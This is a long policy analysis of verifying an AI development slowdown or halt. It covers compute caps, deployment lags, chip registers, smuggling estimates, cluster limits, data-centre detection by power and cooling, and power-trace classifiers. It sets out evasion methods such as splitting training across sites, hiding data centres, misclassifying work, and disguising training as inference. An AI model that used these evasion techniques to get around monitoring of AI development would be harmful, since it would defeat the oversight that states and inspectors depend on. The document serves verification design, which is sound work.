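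In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up AI progress. This makes relabelling harder, since a company gains nothing from making a project ambiguous. Safety researchers whose work looks like capabilities work would lose out. Under a 20% cap, their projects would have to compete for a limited allowance, and a halt would stop them altogether. If experts still could not agree on cases, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exclusions for narrow safety work or narrow product development, which would make the rule simpler and stricter.

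They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This is sensible for a cap, but drafters of a halt would need to define "little" as an absolute amount. One percent of a fleet of a million H100s is 10,000 chips, which could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 35% utilization, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

### How much could go unnoticed

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is good enough to verify a slowdown. A company that has to cut its capabilities research has strong reasons to misreport how much it does. They list seven attacks on the method, and two of the attacks that worry them most can be carried out without an explicit lie.

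A company's own log can be accurate but leave out work done on external compute, for example when another company generates training data and sells it to the first. The earlier proposal would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors would then need to examine contracts and data sources as well as chips.

The other is misclassification. Staff who want a project to continue can persuade themselves that it belongs in a permitted category, and many such small decisions could shift the total. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure state that the company is doing neither. Executives would then be making a specific claim that could later prove false.

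Dean and Larsen think that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies try hard to evade the rule. This figure is a projection for an audit system that companies have yet to build, so it is better used as a design target than as a known error rate. Larsen and Dean (2026) say on the project's blog that they published quickly because the matter is urgent, and that they are not very confident in any given detail.

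How much a 6% error would allow depends on the rule. The cautious assumption is that the error is 6% of all the company's compute. A company with a 15% cap could then actually use 21%, which is 40% more than its allowance. If the error were 6% of the reported share, the true share would stay below 16%.

A simple model of research helps to show how much the larger error matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this relationship:

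software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour, including work done by AI, stays the same, using 21% of compute instead of 15% makes software progress about 16% faster, so the cap would still have most of its intended effect. Under a halt, however, the permitted share is zero. A company that had used 66% of compute and secretly kept 6% would continue at about a third of its former pace. Its actual pace would probably be slower, because a secret project could not employ everyone and AI workers need compute too. Even so, an audit that is accurate enough for a cap could miss a serious research program during a halt.

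Measurements from outside the chips could reduce the error. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training or running inference. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals containing prohibited training, even when it was disguised in one of five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

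It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A more serious problem is that the detector depends on example recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making these recordings, the detector can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

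Detecting training also doesn't solve the classification problem. Generating training data and producing a model's attempts during reinforcement learning are both inference, yet both count as capabilities work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way to prove that a computing cluster ran nothing undeclared, but leaves others to judge whether the declared work complies. Better instruments can make the log more complete, but people would still have to judge the purpose of each entry.

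### Compute caps compared with limits on model use

The main alternative is to restrict which AI models may help with AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) describes two versions. Under a deployment lag, a company may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, or models no more capable than those. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a fixed capability level. The AI Futures Project earlier proposed a nine-month lag. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research, though Brinton does not think this alone would slow development enough.

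These limits look easier to check because a model's identity is a fact, whereas people can often disagree about an experiment's purpose. Cryptography may eventually help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. The computing overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). If a company proved one response in every thousand, chosen at random, the proofs would add roughly 7% to 10% to the computing it uses for inference. That might be practical, but the proofs would not cover responses that the company never declared.

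Lifland argues that verifying a lag requires the same audit as verifying a compute cap, plus further checks. Auditors must account for all the company's compute and then check that no internal workload runs a restricted model. They must also separate internal from external use, because a company could do its research with a model it offers to customers, or with another company's model. Unless the rule bans all internal use of newer models, auditors must also decide whether a given task counts as AI research.

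Small errors also matter more for a lag than for a compute cap, because running a model takes far less compute than developing one. At 10% utilization, 1,000 H100s could generate about 500,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Ignoring the compute needed to read inputs, that is enough for 10,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Those chips would be only 0.1% of a fleet of a million H100s, far below a 6% error. A developer would need much more hardware to gain much from breaking a compute cap.

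A cap is therefore easier to verify, despite the trouble with definitions, but Lifland and Dean rate caps as only similar to lags or slightly better overall. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has longer-term benefits. Tadepalli's analysis gives some further support to caps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli accounts for growth in research compute and puts AI's share below 50%, which makes compute a more important input to restrict.

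### Whether a share can trigger a halt

A company's capabilities share is a poor sign that AI has become dangerous. A start-up that uses 90% of its 10,000 chips for research has a much higher share than a large developer that uses 20% of its million chips, but it uses less than a twentieth as much compute for research.

 

The share of compute used for research can also fall without any cut in research. A company that uses 64% of its 500,000 chips for capabilities research has 320,000 research chips. If it expands to 1.6 million chips and uses all the new ones for customers, the share drops to 20%, but it still has 320,000 research chips. Developers are adding chips quickly, so a trigger based on the share would weaken even if nobody cheated.

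The share works better as part of the response once something else has triggered it. For example, IFP, a US think tank, proposes that policymakers decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research to uses such as serving customers and building applications.

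For a full halt, the AI Futures Project describes a simple version in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Auditors would not need to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the rule would ban both. Companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently, but any frontier training would break the rule.

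Auditors would need more access and stronger equipment between rival states than inside one country. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a design that uses network taps to record data passing through a cluster's network and repeats computations in an environment that releases only a report in an agreed format. The AI Futures Project thinks governments must develop such hardware soon. If they had to halt without it, each country might have to shut down most of its GPUs for a time.

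Auditors could make the share a more useful trigger by multiplying it by the company's total compute. A limit on the resulting number of chip-hours would not loosen when a company bought more chips for its customers. But the result is accurate only if the total is, which is why Lifland expects nearly every pacing plan to need a verified inventory of chips and a record of their use.

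## Chip counts and cluster size

A treaty could limit the number of chips a company or country owns, the number in any one cluster (a group of chips connected closely enough to work on a single job), or the computing speed of each chip. These measures can give very different results for the same company, though discussions of hardware limits often merge them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, together as fast as about 852,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Neither number shows how large CoreWeave's biggest cluster was, and a limit on cluster size would not restrict how many clusters it built.

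### Chips built to fit the rules

When the United States has limited exports of individual chips, Nvidia has designed new ones that comply. In October 2022, the US began restricting exports to China of chips with certain characteristics, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which met the specifications. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections. After the US tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia developed the H20, a much slower chip that complied with the new limits. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US imposed a further licensing requirement in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

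These chips could be bought and sold legally because Nvidia had restructured its products to fit the limits. Epoch AI equates the H20s to about 220,000 H100s, so customers paid about $82,000 for the speed of one H100, while flagship GPUs cost roughly $30,000 to $40,000 each in 2025. Chinese buyers had few alternatives, which probably explains much of the difference. But the H20 also has plenty of fast memory, which is valuable for running models and is not included in a measure of arithmetic speed.

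Speed per chip determines which chips the parties have to track, but it would not work as the trigger for a halt, because a developer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. If a treaty sets a precise speed threshold, manufacturers can design a chip just below it and sell it untracked. Drafters could instead set the threshold far below the speed of any chip worth using for frontier training. They could also cover memory and connections, and let a technical body add new chips without renegotiating the treaty.

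### Agreeing on a unit

Once the parties know which chips count, they need a way to add them up. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the 16-bit speed. A treaty would have to specify whether to divide that speed by the H100's 8-bit or 16-bit speed, since using the 8-bit speed can cut the chip's weight by up to half. A country whose chips lacked 8-bit arithmetic would prefer the 8-bit divisor, which would make its stock look smaller, while its rival would prefer the 16-bit divisor.

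US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Doing twice as many operations at half the precision therefore does not raise a chip's score. The H100 and H800 both score about 15,800, although the H800 has slower connections. Memory does not affect the score either.

Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can also magnify errors. Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk both estimated how many chips smugglers took into China in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate was 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in physical chips but 54% higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were recent models.

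The parties could avoid some of these disputes by registering each physical chip by model and serial number. They could later convert the totals into any unit, or change the weights, without another round of inspections.

### From the factory to the data center

Counting chips at the source is practical because few companies make them. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, and Taiwan does 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, share the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. Inspectors could compare the memory makers' sales with the number of AI chips that factories declare.

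China's own production would be harder for outsiders to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. That could still supply large training runs, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that gives every advanced chip a unique identifier and follows it from fabrication to destruction. It compares this to nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors check that the material entering a system matches what remains or has left. For chips, the balance would be:

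chips made = chips at registered sites + chips in transit + chips certified as destroyed + chips missing

Each category in a chip count needs its own evidence. Chips in transit are a large category, because weeks or months can pass between Nvidia recording a sale and a data center switching the chips on. Claims of destruction need proof because owners could report working chips as broken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

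After leaving the factory, chips often pass through server builders, distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors, but many small resellers around the world. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate several ways to check where the chips end up. They focus on US export controls but expect the methods to be useful for international agreements too.

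| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Smugglers can forge documents |
| Remote video inspection | Views the data center on camera | Medium | The operator can stage the scene or fake the video |
| On-site inspection | Visits the site and compares serial numbers with records | High | Visits are costly and need many staff |
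| Random return request | Asks the owner to send back a chip at short notice | High | Export authorities have not yet used it |
| Response delay | Times a chip's replies to servers in known places | High | It reveals little while chips are in transit or storage |

The delay method works because signals travel through optical fibre at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server within two milliseconds, it can be at most 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the method can prove that a chip is near a given place. The chip must also prove its identity, or another chip nearby could answer for it. For export controls, it may be enough to know that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China. A halt would need more precision, because a government could move chips from a registered data center to a hidden one 50 kilometres away with little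 effect on the delay.

Even physical inspections can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the real servers, so they put non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in their place. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering.

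A program of random return requests could be fairly small. At 35% utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasting four months needs about 28,000 H100s. If that many chips were missing from a register of 20 million, about 2,100 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. However, a chip can also be missing because of an ordinary breakdown or clerical error. If these affect more than about one chip in 700, the 28,000 missing chips will not stand out unless owners have to hand over broken ones.

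### What the ownership tally leaves open

The closest thing to a world register of chips today is public research on who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to an owning company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to various others. These counts are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI uses the same ownership categories and treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a similar total.

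Most of the 4.5 million untraced chips are probably doing ordinary work. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies are the most important owners in the "other" category, which also includes nationally backed AI projects, businesses and research laboratories. It assigns chips to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports, so an owner can be absent just because nobody has published figures about it. The Chinese category combines many buyers who acquired chips through official channels.

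Epoch AI's ownership data also does not track where the chips are, and its separate catalogue of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. A company in the traced group could run some of its chips at a site that no inspector has visited. The 28,000 chips needed for the example above are about 0.6% of the untraced total and 0.2% of the traced total. Researchers cannot estimate ownership that precisely, so they cannot use the tally to detect a hidden cluster of this size or rule one out.

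The tally is more useful as a guide to the work needed to build a register. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could start with these companies, then spend most of their effort on the many smaller owners.

The timing of a register also matters, because tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding ones already sold, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so a register that began with new chips could soon cover most of the world's stock. The older chips would still not be safe to ignore, because a training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's stock they make up. States that expect a halt might also stockpile chips before it starts, or refuse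 to list the ones in military data centers.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling is more direct evidence that chips disappear from the official supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for claims that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect only about a quarter of smuggled computing power. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China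 by the amount each sold, which gave about 700,000.

Two alleged cases account for about nine tenths of the computing power in the first method's database. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth to China, and other passages suggest that at least half of the chips ended up there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued servers containing only about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs may have gone to China, but nobody has proved that they did.

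*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 physical chips were smuggled in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. This earlier estimate gives Epoch AI's figure some support, but the two are not independent because Epoch AI based part of its method on the CNAS model. Trade statistics are a better cross-check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling.

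In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 servers containing some of Nvidia's best chips and described an Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In October, the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against a company owner who allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *5G CATS* (2026), which argues for chips that can confirm their own location, notes that investigators in such cases reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. That would be too late for a halt if the buyer had already finished training.

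Trade records also miss many diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, used them to identify 50 diverted shipments of restricted GPUs between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That total is a tiny fraction of the value alleged in the Super Micro indictment alone.

Less smuggling might occur under a treaty than this record suggests. Chinese law did not prohibit selling the chips inside China, and the Chinese government had never agreed to keep them out. Under a halt agreement, both governments would have promised to stop such sales, which would make it harder for a company to evade the rules. But a state that wanted a secret program could use chips that smugglers had already delivered, and Barnett warns that these may not appear in any formal records. Even Epoch AI's lower figure of 290,000 is about ten times the number of chips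 needed for a four-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty might therefore need to start with an amnesty for smuggled chips, because their owners would otherwise have a strong reason not to register them.

### Why a cluster limit invites splitting

Many proposals focus on clusters because there are fewer of them than chips and large ones are easier to find. These proposals would require anyone with a cluster above a certain size to register it or move the chips to a monitored data center. But sites in different places can train one model together by exchanging updates over a network, so a developer can keep each site below the limit while the total is far above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this "compute structuring", which recalls the banking offence of splitting deposits to avoid a reporting requirement.

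*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a developer could pass 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP with hardware costing about $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion respectively, using clusters too small to require registration under any existing proposal. A start-up could afford the first two amounts, and a large technology company or a state could afford the third. The cost rises much faster than computation, increasing more than 120-fold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster limit therefore makes large violations expensive, but it cannot stop a determined state.

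Barnett lists several possible responses, the first of which is to cap the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. Training requires a lot of memory for the model and the calculations used to update it, so a cap would limit the size of model that small sites could train. It would also cover chips like the H20, which have unusually large memory for their speed.

Regulators could also lower the cluster limit, which would force an evader to spread the work across smaller clusters but would bring more harmless users under the rules. The strictest draft that Koopmanschap and Barten examined already sets the limit at 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, so a lower limit would reach many universities and small businesses.

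Internet providers could look for the data transfers that link the sites. Barnett warns that a competent adversary might disguise these transfers, and a state may also control the providers. Intelligence agencies could search for such operations directly, but other countries might not trust the evidence if an agency refuses to reveal its source.

Regulators can also add sites together, as a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 does for Chinese companies that use chips abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to 박's Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026).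 The count combines linked data centers and includes computing power that a company obtains through third parties.

A halt agreement could extend this principle to everything that one owner or user controls, whether or not the sites are linked. An evader would then divide the chips among companies that look unrelated. Avellar and Grunewald describe customer checks that search corporate filings for hidden ownership, and rate them as moderately effective. These checks work better against companies than against a state, which can create convincing front companies and control the filings.

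### Why a chip register copes better

The total number of chips is harder to manipulate than cluster size because splitting a cluster does not reduce it. Ten sites with 3,000 chips each appear in a complete register as 30,000 chips, and inspectors do not have to prove that the sites worked together. Splitting usually increases the total, because slow connections between sites waste some computing time and developers need more chips to make up for it.

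*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of data centers for this reason. It considers a state that spreads its training over many clusters of 5,000 chips each. If the state already had the chips, it could probably hide every cluster, so the best opportunity to stop it is when it tries to acquire the chips.

A register is also easier to adapt if a treaty lowers its thresholds. Under a cluster limit, inspectors have to find and inspect a new group of sites after each reduction. A register that covers every advanced chip already contains the smaller sites, so inspectors only need to search it again using the lower threshold, though they would still have more sites to monitor.

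Even a complete register would not show what the chips are doing, so a company could train a forbidden model on correctly registered chips. Baker and colleagues address this in their proposal for layered verification, which divides the problem into four tasks. For declared work, inspectors check that models and their outputs came from the process the developer described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, they check that the known data centers have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

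Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for these tasks. One uses security features built into the chips, which could record the chips' activity for confidential analysis. This gives the fullest view, but insecure chips might need replacing. Two layers use separate devices that monitor the chips from outside and could be fitted to existing equipment. The remaining three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The layers are largely independent, so a cheater who defeated one would still have to get past the others. This independence is also useful between rivals, since China might not trust security features in a chip designed by an American company but could accept a device that both countries had built and inspected.

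Most of this equipment works only on chips that inspectors can reach. The register can show that 30,000 chips are missing but not where they went, so inspectors would have to look for the buildings that hold them.

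## Data-center power draw

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a building that holds thousands of them needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Inspectors can look for both without knowing who bought the chips. At sites they already know about, inspectors can also use power draw to help tell whether chips are training a model or answering users, because it rises and falls differently in each case.

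A treaty could also limit power directly, but this would only roughly limit computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts an H100's consumption at 700 watts. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1,000 watts per chip for the whole facility. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 1,500 watts per chip, including servers and networking. A limit of 100 megawatts (MW) could therefore allow 67,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on which facility estimate is used, and newer chips do more work per watt.

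### How small a site can be before it blends in

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a data center must be before it no longer looks like one. Cooling equipment is the main clue. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Yet the chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

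A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes found on roofs or concrete pads at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive visible features, because its outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Even small sites can do a lot of training if they have enough time. These are the totals for H100s at 35% utilization:

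| Chips | Steady power | Training in four months | Training in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

In a year, a developer with 1,000 chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a building that draws about as much power as a hospital. A developer with 100 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the strictest draft agreement. Evading detection by using fewer chips mainly makes training slower, so searching for buildings by their power draw works much better for agreements with high limits than for strict ones.

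The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could spot half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. A classifier can also raise false alarms. If a country has a million sizeable buildings and the classifier wrongly flags one in a hundred, inspectors get 10,000 false leads.

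Knowing where to look for a data center is also harder than recognizing one in an image. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers use satellite images, permits and company statements to study a site once they know it exists. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI warns that it may never hear of some obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Clymer's classifier began to fail at 10 MW, a tenth of that size. Epoch AI's catalogue covers facilities with about 15% of the world's frontier chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large facilities.

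Infrared images could help a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. However, it warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

### Hiding a large site

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, a four-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP could escape notice. It would use 28,000 H100s and draw roughly 28 to 42 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

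Electricity records are a second way to search for data centers, which draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, which would make especially good cover because they are also buildings full of hot computers. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW and the largest up to 500 MW.

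There are few enough large data centers that inspectors could check them all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, with 70% confidence. The true number was probably higher even then, because the estimate missed many Chinese sites and sites that companies run for their own use. Still, visiting 1,325 sites in a year would take fewer than four visits a day. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses draw similar amounts of power.

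Inspectors could shorten the list of sites to visit by checking whether each site's declared business explains its electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to economists' use of China's energy consumption to question its reported growth. A smelter that uses twice as much electricity as its metal output requires would warrant a visit. Inspectors need electricity figures from the utility, their own meters on the grid, or espionage.

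None of those sources covers a site that generates its own power. According to TechSpot, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis, possibly to get faster approval. Epoch AI's researchers could see the connected turbines and the batteries in public satellite images. On-site generation removes the utility record but adds large outdoor equipment. That equipment will become less suspicious if more data centers build their own power plants, which Koopmanschap and Barten think government policy may encourage.

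An operator can also choose a place where the heat is hard to detect. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, where they would draw 150 to 200 MW. In a current faster than about 0.17 metres per second, even 200 MW would warm the surface by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Satellites would therefore probably miss the site once it was running.

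Detection would be more likely during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the required power cables. These ships carry tracking transponders. Maintenance would also help reveal the site, because large training runs need constant repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

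Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would do better with an underground site, or best of all an ordinary-looking industrial building, where equipment could arrive in normal shipments and staff could come and go without attracting attention. Such a site may be easier to detect once it is running, but its construction is much easier to hide. A state that expected a halt could also finish building before monitoring began.

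### Power as a cue for inspection

Proposals differ in how much they rely on finding data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead, because a state can scatter its chips across many small clusters. The draft agreement on superintelligence, which shares an author with that paper, lists power monitoring as one way to find chips and has inspectors visit sites that other methods flag. The draft also notes that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

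These positions are mostly compatible. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that these two both include chip tracking and power monitoring. A register works best for chips made after the agreement starts, while power monitoring can help locate undeclared chips bought earlier. If the register shows that 30,000 chips are missing, inspectors can look for an unexplained load of about 30 MW or more, or for several smaller ones.

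A complete chip register with no chips missing is good evidence that no large hidden site exists. A power survey with no unexplained loads is much weaker evidence, because a site may have its own generators or sit inside a steelworks. Governments should not treat a clean power survey as proof of compliance. They also should not halt training because of an unexplained load, since the source will often be a cold-storage warehouse or a cryptocurrency mine. An unexplained load is a good enough reason to send inspectors, because a mistake would lead only to an unnecessary visit.

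*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) separates finding evidence of an undeclared nuclear facility from resolving the suspicion. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no comprehensive process of its own for finding such evidence, and its standard safeguards agreements gave it very limited means of resolving suspicions until additional protocols strengthened its powers. National intelligence agencies may already know about a site, but an international inspection can make the finding credible to other countries. An AI treaty that relied on power draw as a cue would likewise need to let inspectors enter undeclared sites.

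### What the electricity total can show

At a declared site, inspectors might hope to check the reported number of operations against the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work this check could miss on Nvidia A100 chips. They divide the energy into three parts:

total energy = (declared operations × energy per operation) + (hidden operations × energy per operation) + overhead

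The meter shows only the total energy used, and the energy per operation varies. A 16-bit operation on the A100 took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the numbers in the calculation. An operator can do the declared work at the low end of that range, while inspectors have to accept a total that fits the high end. The operator can then use the difference for hidden operations, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules each in an 8-bit format.

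Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Each declared operation frees up to 1.09 picojoules, enough for 2.1 hidden operations, so the hidden work can reach about 90% of that capacity. Uncertainty about the overhead adds another 26%, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This is a worst case, and real workloads may never reach all the extremes at once. In tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 19% to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

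The worst case falls to 34% if inspectors repeat the declared work on their own chips and know the clock speed of the operator's chips. No deployable method can measure that speed yet, and without it the figure stays at about 100%. If the hidden work also has to resemble real language-model calculations, and inspectors can assume that the chip never cooled down, the figure drops to 5.9%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would still equal the output of 5,900 chips. Kimpson and colleagues tested only single chips, so the figure for a whole cluster could be quite different.

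### Telling training from other work

The pattern of power use over time is more useful than the total for telling training from inference. Training repeats a forward stage, a backward stage and an optimizer update, which changes the model's parameters. The update depends mostly on memory speed and causes a dip in power. Inference uses only the forward stage.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether an outsider could tell training from inference and other computing by measuring power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second. The recordings covered 17 open models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into the three categories with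 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

A treaty would not need such a fast probe. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept one sample in 256, accuracy fell only to about 95%, because most of the useful signal is at low frequencies.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. The first splits the optimizer update into smaller pieces, and the second slows the chip down. The third, dilution, mixes real training steps with decoy inference. The fourth applies dilution to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of parameters, so each update is short and easy to hide.

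| Disguise | Detected with no disguises in the training data | Detected after training on the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slower chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals across models. For diluted LoRA, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the dip caused by an optimizer update. This raised detection to between 98% and 100% for the classifier trained on the other disguises. They set the rule to cause no new false alarms in the calibration recordings, but it caused some in held-out recordings.

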